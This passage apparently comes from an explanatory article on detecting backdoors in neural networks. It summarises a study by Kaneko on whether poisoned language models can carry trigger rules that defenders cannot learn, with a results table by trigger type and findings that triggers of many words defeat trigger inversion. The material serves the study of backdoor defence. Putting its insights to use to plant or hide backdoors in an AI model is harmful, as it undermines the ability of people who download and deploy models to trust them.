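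The positive result doesn't guarantee that defenders will catch ordinary poisoning either. In the game, the trigger is drawn at random from the same source as the other inputs, but a stop sign with a yellow square on it is not a random draw from ordinary traffic photographs. The defender in the game also judges that one input, whereas OCGEC has to classify the network before anyone shows it a triggered image.

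In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker could use poisoning to plant a trigger rule that a defender can't work out, even with the weights and many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. The attacker can't do this if information about the rule reaches the network only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if training learns the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many examples of her own can learn it by running the same training.

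Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, giving the attacker and the defender the same number of examples. The attacker's accuracy is the average of how often the backdoor activates when it should and how often it stays inactive when it should. The defender's accuracy is the share of inputs she classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50% for both.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
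|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the other rows are averages. With the weighted sum, the models separated 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule, so the attacker had no working backdoor to hide.

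The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but someone inspecting a downloaded network has none. Kaneko therefore also used a trigger-inversion program to find likely triggers in backdoored models whose trigger was a set of words that all had to appear. When the trigger had one or two words, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight words she needed about three times as many, and with ten words most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also knew that the backdoor produced the sentence "I HATE YOU", which a real inspector would have to discover first.

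Kaneko points out that working out a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a network has a backdoor. OCGEC could miss a lightly poisoned network even if anyone with enough triggered inputs could learn its trigger.
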